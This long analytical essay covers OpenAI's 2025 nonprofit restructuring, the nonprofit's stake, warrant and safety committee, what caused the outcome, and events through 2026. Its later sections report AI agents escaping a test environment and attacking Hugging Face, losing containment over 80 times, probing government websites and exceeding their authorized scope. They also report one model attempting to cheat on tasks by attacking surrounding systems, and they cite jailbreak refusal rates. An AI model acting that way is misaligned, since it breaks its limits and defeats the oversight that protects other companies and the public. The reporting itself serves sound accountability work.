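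A better comparison is with what the nonprofit gave up, its claim on all profits above the caps. The value of that claim depends on how much the business eventually pays out and how much investors and employees could take in total before the excess went to the nonprofit. Everyone can only guess at the first amount, but contracts set the second, and OpenAI had not disclosed it when the deal closed.

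The table shows how much the second number matters. Its figures exclude the warrant and the nonprofit's small earlier stake, and they are based on the 26% never shrinking.

| Total that investors and employees could take under the caps | Nonprofit's old claim if OpenAI pays out $1 trillion | Nonprofit's old claim if OpenAI pays out $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $500 billion | $4.5 trillion |
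| $1 trillion | $0 | $4 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $0 | $2 trillion |
| $4 trillion | $0 | $1 trillion |
| *New 26% stake, whatever the caps were* | *$260 billion* | *$1.3 trillion* |

If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit is better off with the new stake unless the caps added up to less than $740 billion. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the new stake is better only if the caps added up to more than $3.7 trillion. Knowing OpenAI's total payout therefore isn't enough to tell whether the nonprofit made a good trade. At $5 trillion, the result ranges from a gain of $300 billion to a loss of $3.2 trillion, depending on the total of the caps.

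Public information about the caps doesn't narrow this down much. OpenAI published the multiple for its first investors but not most of the later ones. Jennings and Bonta may well have seen the figures. Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and Jennings had Moelis to check this. Neither the memorandum nor her announcement gives a value for the old claim.

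The nonprofit can also use the new shares much sooner, an advantage the table leaves out. When the deal closed, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would commit $25 billion to health and to technical work on making society resilient to AI, though it gave no timetable. The old structure offered nothing comparable in 2025.

### The warrant

The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. The company would then be worth more than $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same, and even more if it had issued new ones.

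The further the price is above the target when the warrant expires, the more shares the nonprofit gets, OpenAI explains. Suppose a share is worth $100 at the start, so that the target is $1,000, and the warrant covers 100 million shares. Suppose also that OpenAI settles it in the usual way, by issuing shares worth the difference between the final price and the target:

- At a final price of $950, the nonprofit gets nothing.
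- At $1,100, the difference is $100 a share, or $10 billion in all. At that price, $10 billion is about 9 million shares.
- At $2,000, the difference is $1,000 a share, or $100 billion in all, which is 50 million shares.

The 100 million is invented, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real number and has promised only "significant additional equity". According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), a later tax filing showed that the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares at the end of 2025. Those rights are probably the warrant, though the quoted passage doesn't identify them. If they are, the warrant made up about 16% of the nonprofit's holdings. That is a lot of money, but it doesn't obviously replace an unlimited claim on everything above the caps.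 At a valuation of around $5 trillion, the warrant would only just be starting to pay, while the old claim could have been worth trillions.

Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit, which has to decide whether to halt a release, a reason to favor speed. The nonprofit would lose its whole payment if a delay pushed OpenAI's growth past the deadline. The warrant may also reward risk. If the share price were certain to end at nine times its starting value, the warrant would be worthless. A gamble with an even chance of fifteen times or three times has the same average share price but gives the warrant an even chance of paying.

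How much this matters depends partly on when the share price is measured. The November statement describes a tenfold rise "over the next 15 years", which could suggest that reaching the target early is enough. According to OpenAI, the price is measured at expiration, around October 2040. A rushed release that briefly lifted the shares in 2027 would then add nothing to the warrant's final value, and a two-month delay that year would hardly reduce it. The temptation to rush would arise mainly in the last few years, or in a race for a lasting lead.

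The nonprofit's directors don't receive the money themselves, and their duty is to the mission. The money might still influence them, because a richer charity can do more good, and a director could in good faith count that in favor of a release. The ordinary 26% stake creates a similar incentive on a much larger scale. This conflict already existed under the 2019 structure, where the nonprofit also stood to gain from enormous profits, but the fixed deadline is new.

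### Critics' verdicts and OpenAI's defense

Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin signed the November statement for Not For Private Gain. Hedley was again the only former OpenAI employee among the signers. They judged the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. They most valued the mission-only rule, the SSC's power to halt a release, and the nonprofit's power over the PBC's board. They called the nonprofit's new control "a significant downgrade" from running the company. They also said the financial terms were a loss for the public unless the nonprofit's stake and warrant matched the expected value of its old claim, which they thought unlikely. The statement listed five indicators to watch over the following year.

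They were also cautious about the $25 billion. A nonprofit that owns a quarter of OpenAI might avoid funding research that exposes dangers in OpenAI's models, since the findings could cost the company money, but it might readily fund job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, rejected the deal outright. In its *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, co-president Robert Weissman said that the nonprofit served "at the beck and call" of the business and that OpenAI was trying to entrench this arrangement. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is a little too strong, since the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman in 2023. But he was reinstated, and most of the directors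 who took over afterwards now also sat on the PBC's board.

Public Citizen and Not For Private Gain largely agreed about the nonprofit's past but disagreed about what to do with the nonprofit. Public Citizen had long wanted the authorities to dissolve it and give its assets to new charities. It also argued that a controlling nonprofit would shield the business from the accountability that shareholders impose on public companies. New charities with no ties to OpenAI would have been freer to spend the money well, and the conflict over job training would have disappeared. But neither they nor anyone else with a duty to the public would have had the power to halt a release. Public Citizen's solution makes sense if that power is worthless, but the deal that Not For Private Gain grudgingly accepted is better if there is even a moderate chance that the SSC would use the power against a dangerous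 model.

OpenAI defended the structure as the way to raise capital and attract staff while keeping "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". It pointed out that independent financial advisers had counseled the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. The governance claim is plausible on paper, because no other leading AI company has a charity that can halt a release and must answer to two attorneys general for how it uses that power. The unanimous vote is weaker evidence, since Altman and most of the other voters were about to join the PBC's board.

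OpenAI also said the nonprofit was "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. When the deal closed, Microsoft's stake was about one percentage point larger than the nonprofit's. The nonprofit could overtake Microsoft if the warrant paid out, if Microsoft sold some of its shares, or if Microsoft's stake shrank faster than the nonprofit's as OpenAI raised more money.

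## Did the former employees change the outcome?

OpenAI's nonprofit came out of the restructuring with far more power than it would have had under the December 2024 plan. This is broadly what the former employees wanted, but it doesn't show that they caused it. There is decent evidence that they added support to a case other people were already making, a little evidence that they shaped the terms the attorneys general set in October 2025, and very little that OpenAI's reversal in May 2025 depended on them.

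### The reasons OpenAI gave

The best evidence of what caused the reversal would be minutes of the board's discussions or testimony from directors about why they changed their minds. The public statements are much vaguer. OpenAI said it had decided to keep its nonprofit in control "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. Taylor and Altman used almost the same words, and neither mentioned former employees.

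Taylor and Altman were probably thanking the heads of charities and community groups when they used the vague term "civic leaders". Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta about "the civic and nonprofit leaders who filed this Petition", meaning the coalition of charities, labor leaders and foundations that had petitioned him on 9 April, and referred to the former employees separately. Taylor and Altman's silence about the former employees doesn't prove much, because few companies would publicly credit people who had just sided against them in court.

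The lawyers also wrote that the board made its decision "this month", which means between 1 and 5 May. Not for Private Gain had shared its open letter with the board on 23 April, so the directors had the letter for at least a week before they decided. It is unclear whether the letter persuaded any of them.

The Delaware Attorney General's office (2025) was more pointed in October, saying that OpenAI had changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Public officials have an obvious reason to claim credit, and in May OpenAI had one to flatter two officials who could still go to court to stop it. But the two accounts agree, and they fit the fact that OpenAI could not safely restructure if either attorney general objected.

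Taylor testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the restructured company could attract a broad range of investment, which "significantly derisks our ability to achieve our mission", California Insider reported. That explains why OpenAI wanted a public benefit corporation (PBC), but not why the board decided to keep the nonprofit in charge of it.

Two of the campaigners, who stood to gain from claiming a victory, did not claim one. Asked in May 2025 whether his group had succeeded, Hedley told Frazier and colleagues, "we've not succeeded." Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who signed the May letter with him, was just as wary in 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)* (2025), which discusses the risk that OpenAI would keep the appearance of nonprofit control without the substance. If they were right that OpenAI had conceded little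 in May, there was little change for the former employees to have caused.

### The order of events

OpenAI reversed course 24 days after the former employees offered their brief and 12 days after the open letter came out. But so much else was going on that the timing is weak evidence that they changed the outcome.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About April 2024 | Bonta starts investigating, counting back from his own statement of October 2025 |
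| 9 October 2024 | Jennings opens her review |
| 27 December 2024 | OpenAI publishes its plan, and Encode offers the court a brief against it |
| By 2 January 2025 | Jennings tells the court that she is investigating |
| 29 January 2025 | A coalition of charities asks Bonta to act |
| February 2025 | Musk's group bids $97.4 billion, and the Financial Times reports that OpenAI is considering special voting rights for the nonprofit |
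| 4 March 2025 | The judge denies Musk an injunction but calls his charitable trust claim a toss-up |
| 9 April 2025 | The coalition files a formal petition with Bonta |
| 11 April 2025 | Twelve former employees offer the court their brief |
| 23 April 2025 | Not for Private Gain publishes the open letter |
| Week before 5 May 2025 | The judge lets some of Musk's claims go to trial and refuses the former employees' brief |
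| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI says the nonprofit will keep control |

The February report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights weakens the case for crediting the former employees, who acted two months later. Such rights let a shareholder with a minority of the shares choose most or all of the directors, which is roughly the kind of control OpenAI promised in May.

In April, however, OpenAI was still defending its original plan in court and to journalists, even though it was considering the alternative. Something in the next few weeks, or several things together, made the board commit to the alternative. Possible causes include the former employees' two documents, the petition, the judge's ruling and whatever the attorneys general were saying in private.

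### The attorneys general were already involved

Jennings did not need the former employees to draw her attention to the restructuring. She disclosed in a brief to the federal court that Delaware was investigating the change, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Musk's side replied that her interest was welcome but came too late and could not protect the plaintiffs, Mealey's' *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025) reported. Musk may have been right about the delay, but Jennings still disclosed her investigation more than three months before the former employees acted.

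Unlike outsiders, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta could demand documents from OpenAI. They therefore didn't need anyone else's evidence to learn how the board had reached its decision or what it expected the nonprofit to receive.

Their reviews don't explain why they insisted on control rather than settling for a good price. Hedley said his group had wanted to correct the focus on price, because so much of the public discussion was about the fair market value of the nonprofit's stake. He compared OpenAI to a charity that exists to protect a piece of rainforest but sells it to a lumber company, in which case the forest would be gone even if the price were fair.

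If the attorneys general's staff had been working toward a settlement about money in March and had turned to control in late April, that would be strong evidence of the letter's influence, but their thinking in March isn't public. They had probably seen the central legal argument by then, because Encode had told the same federal court in December that the nonprofit should not sell control at any price. Whitmer, who later pressed that argument alongside Hedley, was the lawyer who signed Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024).

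It is also unclear whether any former employees met with the attorneys general's staff and, if so, what they said. Records of such meetings could considerably change the assessment of the former employees' influence.

### Musk's lawsuit and his bid

Musk's lawsuit put pressure on OpenAI because it threatened to undo the restructuring even after it was finished. The threat became more serious just before the reversal. O'Brien and Beaty reported on 5 May that the judge had dismissed some of Musk's claims the previous week and allowed others to go to trial. That ruling gave OpenAI good reason to make its plan easier to defend.

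In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion. A few weeks later Musk's group offered more than three times as much for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's directors thought the offer was a sham, but if they gave up control for much less, they could expect Jennings and Bonta to ask why. They avoided that question by keeping control. In their May letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the bid "would have no relevance" even if it had been genuine, because control of the business wasn't changing hands.

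Still, Musk was a poor messenger for this objection. In mid-April, Bonta's office declined to join his lawsuit. Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the office did not see how the lawsuit served the public interest and thought Musk wanted OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Bonta could take the same objection much more seriously from people who weren't trying to buy the company.

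### The EyesOnOpenAI coalition

Charities had been making that objection since January. On 29 January, a coalition of Californian organizations asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's nonprofit assets, which some estimates put as high as $157 billion, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025). The advocacy group LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation, a large community foundation, led the coalition, which became known as EyesOnOpenAI.

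The petition of 9 April was a more serious step than an open letter, which officials don't have to answer. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported that the coalition had about 60 members and that a formal petition would oblige Bonta to respond. The coalition also had influence in California, where Bonta holds office, because its members included labor leaders and charities with a long record there.

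But the coalition and the former employees wanted different things. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the coalition asked Bonta to halt the conversion until he had determined the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits. Fred Blackwell, who runs the foundation, accepted that operating as a nonprofit "may no longer suit OpenAI" and objected mainly to the company keeping the nonprofit's assets.

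OpenAI's decision in May was therefore much closer to what the former employees wanted, which is probably the best evidence that their side of the argument mattered. If the coalition had been the main influence, OpenAI might have offered a larger payment and still ended the nonprofit's control.

The coalition could instead have caused the reversal, even without getting what it asked for. Keeping the nonprofit in control was a cheap way to answer the coalition. If control wasn't for sale, OpenAI didn't have to pay for it, which is roughly what its lawyers told Bonta. The coalition's petition had also complained that the nonprofit would lose all control over OpenAI's core work, so its objections overlapped with the former employees'.

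The coalition wasn't satisfied. After the announcement, Blackwell said OpenAI should transfer its charitable assets to an independent public trust with no ties to for-profit interests, as quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*. The coalition later asked Bonta for an independent valuation before OpenAI sold shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project.

State legislators seem to have mattered less. A California bill was meant to block OpenAI's move, but 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* links to a news report whose headline describes the bill as "gutted".

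### Investors' deadlines

Investors had asked for a simpler structure, but their deadlines were one cause of the decision to keep the nonprofit in charge. OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive all the money from its latest funding round, and investors in the previous round had set a deadline of October 2026.

On 5 May OpenAI had less than eight months until its deadline. If Jennings or Bonta had sued, the company might have won the case and still missed the deadline. Musk's trial was not due to start until March 2026. The prospect of a long case is enough to make a settlement attractive, so an attorney general in this position doesn't have to prove that the plan is illegal.

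OpenAI also gave up fairly little by leaving the nonprofit in control. Altman told reporters that a "fully normal company" might raise money more easily, but that the revised plan was "well over the bar of what we need", as O'Brien and Beaty reported. Two days later, The Decoder reported that important investors appeared to accept the plan. Altman said SoftBank had reaffirmed that it would invest up to $30 billion. He had an interest in sounding confident, but OpenAI did complete the restructuring with the nonprofit still choosing the directors.

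The deadlines gave the most leverage to those who could delay the deal, namely the attorneys general, Microsoft and possibly the judge. The former employees couldn't delay it, so any effect they had on the reversal probably came through the people who could.

### Matching the requests with the October terms

The October terms look like better evidence of influence, because there are many of them and several at least partly match specific requests in the letters.

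| What the April or May letter requested | Result in October 2025 | Where else the idea could have come from |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit in every decision | Only in safety and security decisions | The capped-profit company's operating agreement |
| The nonprofit keeps its power to run the business | No, but it appoints the PBC's directors and can halt a release | The voting rights OpenAI considered in February, and its existing safety committee |
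| The nonprofit can dismiss the PBC's directors and executives | Directors only | The same voting rights |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | OpenAI's earlier commitment |
| The Charter continues to apply, including the stop-and-assist commitment | Yes, but not in the PBC's certificate | The operating agreement, and Encode's brief |
| The nonprofit has the staff and information it needs for oversight | The PBC must provide employees, research and models | Ordinary practice in mergers |
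| Investors' profits stay capped | No | |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No | |

A match between a letter's request and a term the attorneys general required is evidence of influence only if they would have been less likely to require the term without the letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had an 80% chance of requiring a majority of independent directors without the letter and a 90% chance with it. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the letter had influenced them should raise that estimate only to 53% after seeing the requirement. For an unusual term, with a 10% chance without the letter and a 40% chance with it, the estimate should rise to 80%.

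Most of the matches are of the first kind. The former employees and their allies asked OpenAI to keep promises it had already made, and enforcing a charity's purpose is an attorney general's job. Even without the letter, lawyers in Delaware would have found the same promises in the Charter, the operating agreement and Altman's Senate testimony.

A simpler explanation for the pattern of wins and losses is how much each request would have cost investors. The two that failed outright, the profit caps and ownership of AGI, would have cost them the most, and the requests that succeeded cost them much less. Attorneys general who were bargaining only for what OpenAI could give up without losing its funding would have ended up with a similar list. Even the signatories of the May letter had set both costly requests aside.

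Some of the best terms don't match a specific request. Not For Private Gain called the nonprofit's approval rights over safety decisions the most important change from the original proposal. But the five people who signed the May letter hadn't asked for a safety committee with the power to halt a release. OpenAI already had the committee, and the attorneys general built on it. The former employees also had little to do with the size of the nonprofit's 26% stake, since they had argued that price was the wrong question. Musk's bid, the coalition and Delaware's financial advisers are all more likely causes.

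### Three possible traces of influence

The nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's directors is one of the terms the former employees are more likely to have influenced. In early May, OpenAI had reportedly not decided whether to grant it. On 12 May, Not For Private Gain told the attorneys general that the power to dismiss executives and directors was "the most fundamental power" to secure. Three days later, OpenAI's lawyers promised Bonta that the nonprofit could remove the directors at any time and for any reason. The timing fits very well with the former employees having influenced the decision, but three days is a short time for a board to change its mind on something this important. Jennings had also said on 5 May that she would check whether the nonprofit kept appropriate control, so her staff may already have been asking about dismissals.

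The Charter is another possible example of the former employees' influence. A lawyer in Jennings's office described it as one of the key concessions Delaware had won, and the April letter had strongly emphasized its stop-and-assist commitment. Someone negotiating over shares and board seats could easily have overlooked a statement of principles from 2018. The letter may have drawn attention to it, but the operating agreement also put the Charter ahead of profit, so a careful lawyer would have found it anyway.

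Whitmer offered a third clue in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview recorded a week after the deal. One of the agreements with the attorneys general used the word "primacy" for the mission's priority. He said this wasn't a standard term but was one his group had used in its advocacy, and that perhaps somebody had been paying attention. He considered this a small signal, and it is probably even weaker than he thought. The attorneys general could have taken the word from OpenAI, whose website had described "the primacy of the mission above all" in 2023, in a passage that his group quoted in the May letter.

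### What former employees could add

It is easier to show that the former employees strengthened a case already under way. There is some evidence that journalists and OpenAI took their views seriously. On the day of the reversal, O'Brien and Beaty described former employees and charities as the advocates who had asked the attorneys general to step in. OpenAI's lawyers quoted the twelve's praise of the 2019 structure to argue to Bonta that it had served the mission, so they probably expected the opinions of former staff to matter.

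Whitmer thought outside pressure had helped by showing the attorneys general that they had public support for confronting a rich and powerful company, and by helping their staff understand what was unusual about the case. He told 80,000 Hours that the group saw itself as "adjunct helpers" to the two offices. It told the offices that they could doubt AGI was likely as long as they recognized that OpenAI's founders had believed it was, and had written the charity's rules for a world in which it happened.

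Former employees are particularly well suited to giving that second kind of help. A lawyer who normally oversees hospitals or family foundations may see a dispute about voting rights as routine, and someone who has worked at OpenAI can explain why the people choosing the directors might one day decide whether to release a dangerous model. Hedley was at OpenAI when it was planning the capped-profit company, and he said its staff had foreseen that investors and employees would eventually want the safeguards removed.

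The former employees were also harder to dismiss than Musk, because they weren't bidding for the company and some of them stood to lose money if their opposition succeeded.

The former employees' contribution is still hard to separate from everyone else's. Nobel laureates and law professors had also signed the open letter, and Hedley was the only former employee behind the group's two later documents. Whitmer, whose organization had spent a year on the campaign, said of the outside pressure, "I don't think we'll ever really know", though he felt it had had a big impact.

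### What would probably have happened without them

OpenAI would probably still have promised in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control if no former employee had signed anything that April and the attorneys general, Musk, Encode and the coalition had acted as they did. The two reviews were well advanced, the deadlines made a long fight expensive, and OpenAI had an alternative that its investors could accept. The announcement might have come in the summer rather than in May. As a rough guess, there is a four in five chance that the nonprofit would have kept the power to choose the PBC's directors.

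The most plausible alternative is a settlement about money. The petitioners had compared OpenAI to nonprofit health providers that became for-profit in the 1990s, and wanted independent charities to receive the value of OpenAI's assets. Jennings and Bonta could have decided that a very large payment was the most they could get. The nonprofit might then have become richer than it is now, but with no say over what OpenAI released. The former employees and their co-signatories were among the clearest opponents of such a deal, and making it harder to accept may have been their most useful contribution.

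The former employees' effect on the details of the October terms is much less certain. Even without them, the terms would probably have included a majority of independent directors and some power for the safety committee. The odds are closer to even that the terms would have included the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, or given the Charter the same place. These estimates could change if either attorney general's office released its files. A single email in which a member of Jennings's staff cited the open letter while drafting the mission-only rule would be better evidence of influence than any public statement by OpenAI or its critics.

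## Has the new structure restrained OpenAI since?

There is little public evidence that the new structure has restrained OpenAI. The clearest gain from the October 2025 terms so far is one well-qualified director. OpenAI delayed, paused and shelved work on dangerous models in 2026, but no public evidence shows that the nonprofit had a part in those decisions. In November 2026, Bonta sued the nonprofit and the PBC together under laws that apply to any business.

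### Five things to watch

In its November statement, Not For Private Gain named five indicators that would show over the following year whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously.

| Indicator | Record to December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Directors on both boards take their two duties seriously | Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board | Nothing public on how they separate the roles |
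| A new independent nonprofit director with relevant expertise | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026 | Met |
| An independent and qualified chief executive for the nonprofit | A search began in March 2026 and had produced nobody by the middle of the year | Apparently not met |
| Staff and money for the SSC | One new member | Nothing public on staff or budget |
| Better public reporting | Detailed reports on security incidents, but little on governance | Mostly not met |

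### Directors on both boards

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, would join both boards, raising the number of directors on both from seven to nine. Their experience is useful to a company about to sell shares to the public, but less obviously useful for deciding whether a model is safe, which is now the nonprofit's most important job. The nonprofit chooses the PBC's directors, so it could presumably have put the two men on that board alone.

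Not For Private Gain encouraged OpenAI to explain in its public reports how the shared directors manage their two roles. OpenAI does not appear to have done so. Outsiders don't know, for example, whether the nonprofit's board ever meets without the PBC's managers or has ever disagreed with the PBC's board.

Some directors also have business interests of their own. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website on which critics grade OpenAI's first year under the terms, cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after agreeing the terms with Bonta. The critics write that Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal equity in Cerebras. They also point out that Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which OpenAI counts among its "Frontier Partners".

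None of this proves wrongdoing, since directors can declare an interest and leave the room while the others vote. But a director who owns part of a chip supplier benefits financially when OpenAI trains bigger models, and could lose money from a long pause. Not For Private Gain had raised concerns about this kind of outside tie.

### A safety researcher joins the nonprofit

The nonprofit did much better on the second indicator. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government body that tests advanced AI models. He is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

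The attorneys general had required OpenAI to appoint a second director of this kind within a year, and it did so about seven weeks early. OpenAI had originally planned to move an existing director off the PBC's board, according to its description of its structure. Recruiting an outsider instead added far more expertise but left all nine shared directors on both boards.

*OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may be a public relations move. That suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI appointed him less than two months after admitting that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Christiano has the same vote whatever OpenAI's motive was.

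The committee's size limits Christiano more. Fortune (2025) reported that the SSC had four members in November 2025. Kolter, its chair, was then the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board, so the other three presumably sat on both. If all four have stayed, Christiano and Kolter hold two of five seats, and the three directors on both boards can outvote them.

The appointment also took one of the government's most experienced people away from evaluating models. Christiano kept his government post, but the nonprofit said he would recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from matters involving OpenAI.

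### An empty office and an unknown budget

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was looking for an executive director for the nonprofit. It had not named one by the middle of the year, according to Inside Philanthropy, and does not appear to have done so since. Even a successful search may not satisfy the indicator, because Inside Philanthropy describes the job as running the philanthropy, while Not For Private Gain called for someone independent of the PBC who knew enough to oversee its safety decisions.

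The vacancy matters because the PBC must lend researchers and models to the nonprofit, and a full-time chief executive would be the obvious person to request them.

It is also unclear whether the SSC has any staff of its own. *OpenAI Report Card* says the California terms require proper staffing. That may overstate the terms, since Not For Private Gain presented staff and outside experts as something OpenAI could provide to show good faith, not as one of the 20 concessions.

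The same critics write that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. They count the closures as part of the record since the restructuring, but OpenAI had already disbanded one of the teams, Superalignment, in May 2024. The Preparedness closure is more relevant because the SSC depends largely on what the PBC's own safety staff find. If the PBC had fewer people looking for risks, the SSC would need more help of its own.

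### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI has been fairly open about what its models did. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the company published technical reports and commissioned independent ones after the Hugging Face attack, and later disclosed that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Census Bureau websites.

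OpenAI has been much less open about who decides. Not For Private Gain asked it to immediately disclose the warrant's economics, the documents that define the SSC's role, and its plans for carrying out the stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of these.

It is unclear whether the PBC's first annual report on its progress toward the mission is public. Even if it is, the PBC's board decides what to include, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability pointed out in *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (The Conversation).

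That article pointed out that the nonprofit's 2023 tax filing described its aim as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", while the next filing, released in November 2025, left out "safely". The change looks bad, but it probably has little legal effect, because the nonprofit's legal purpose, as stated in its 2020 articles, never included the word, and the mission-only rule for safety decisions is a separate term.

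### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first Critical model. In one test Astra built an attack that broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

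OpenAI had some good reasons to think the release was safe. It first limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. When testers tried to get around the restrictions on cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, and Astra still accepted about one in twelve of the harmful requests, so safety depends heavily on the other layers of protection.

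On this evidence, a reasonable board could have approved the release or asked for another month, and the SSC had the power to do either. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says only that "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk", and mentions neither the SSC nor the nonprofit.

The committee may well have reviewed Astra, because overseeing releases is its main job. If it did, outsiders can't tell whether it questioned the evidence closely or accepted management's conclusion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on who is responsible for managing risk, but a general policy can't show who made a particular decision. Christiano joined the SSC six days after the release, so he could not have voted on it as a member. Unless the committee had changed since the previous November, Kolter was the only member with no duty to the PBC's shareholders.

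Not For Private Gain anticipated this difficulty and proposed that the attorneys general require the SSC to record its reasons when it made each important decision, to show that it had considered only the mission. Jennings and Bonta may have such records for Astra, but neither has said so publicly.

### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also slowed its training. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it isolated its systems better and expanded its monitoring. It held back larger runs of reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August after setting new safety and security requirements. AP reported another pause in late September, after agents probed government websites.

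Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This was the most cautious decision of the year, since OpenAI gave up a planned product. It came less than three weeks after Christiano joined the SSC, but no public evidence beyond the timing connects him with it.

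| Decision in 2026 | Who announced or reported it | Documented part for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing Astra's development, August | OpenAI | None |
| Two-week training pause and longer hold on large runs, July to August | OpenAI | None |
| Restarting the largest run, 28 August | OpenAI | None |
| Releasing Astra, 3 September | OpenAI | None |
| Pausing training again, September | OpenAI | None |
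| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Press reports | None |

OpenAI's managers had many reasons to be careful that were unrelated to the nonprofit. Their agents had just attacked another company, regulators were asking questions, and a second serious incident could have ruined the planned share listing. An ordinary company might have made the same choices. Better evidence that the structure restrains OpenAI would be a case in which the SSC blocked a release that managers wanted, or made them add a safeguard they had not planned. There is no public example of either.

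The SSC could plausibly still have had an effect without using its power, because managers who expect a veto may not propose a risky release in the first place. But outsiders would see only a cautious company, and couldn't tell whether the committee was the reason.

### A failure before any release

The former employees and their allies mostly argued about who should decide when to release a model, but the most serious known failure of 2026 happened before release, during testing. In July, experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

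The October 2025 terms give the SSC oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", so it could have asked how OpenAI isolated its agents and who was watching them. The power to approve finished models could not have prevented this incident on its own. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, failed to follow its own policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped in the preceding weeks. If he is right, the SSC either did not know about a central weakness in the company's security or did not get it fixed in time.

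OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly cautions that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. It would be useful to know how many OpenAI had reported to the SSC before July.

### What the attorneys general have done

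When the restructuring closed, Jennings warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", and both attorneys general have since used their powers against OpenAI. Neither appears to have publicly accused the company of breaking the October 2025 terms.

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026), he described a cybersecurity inquiry and did not mention the terms or the nonprofit's duties. Delaware then served its own subpoena, about a year after the restructuring, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

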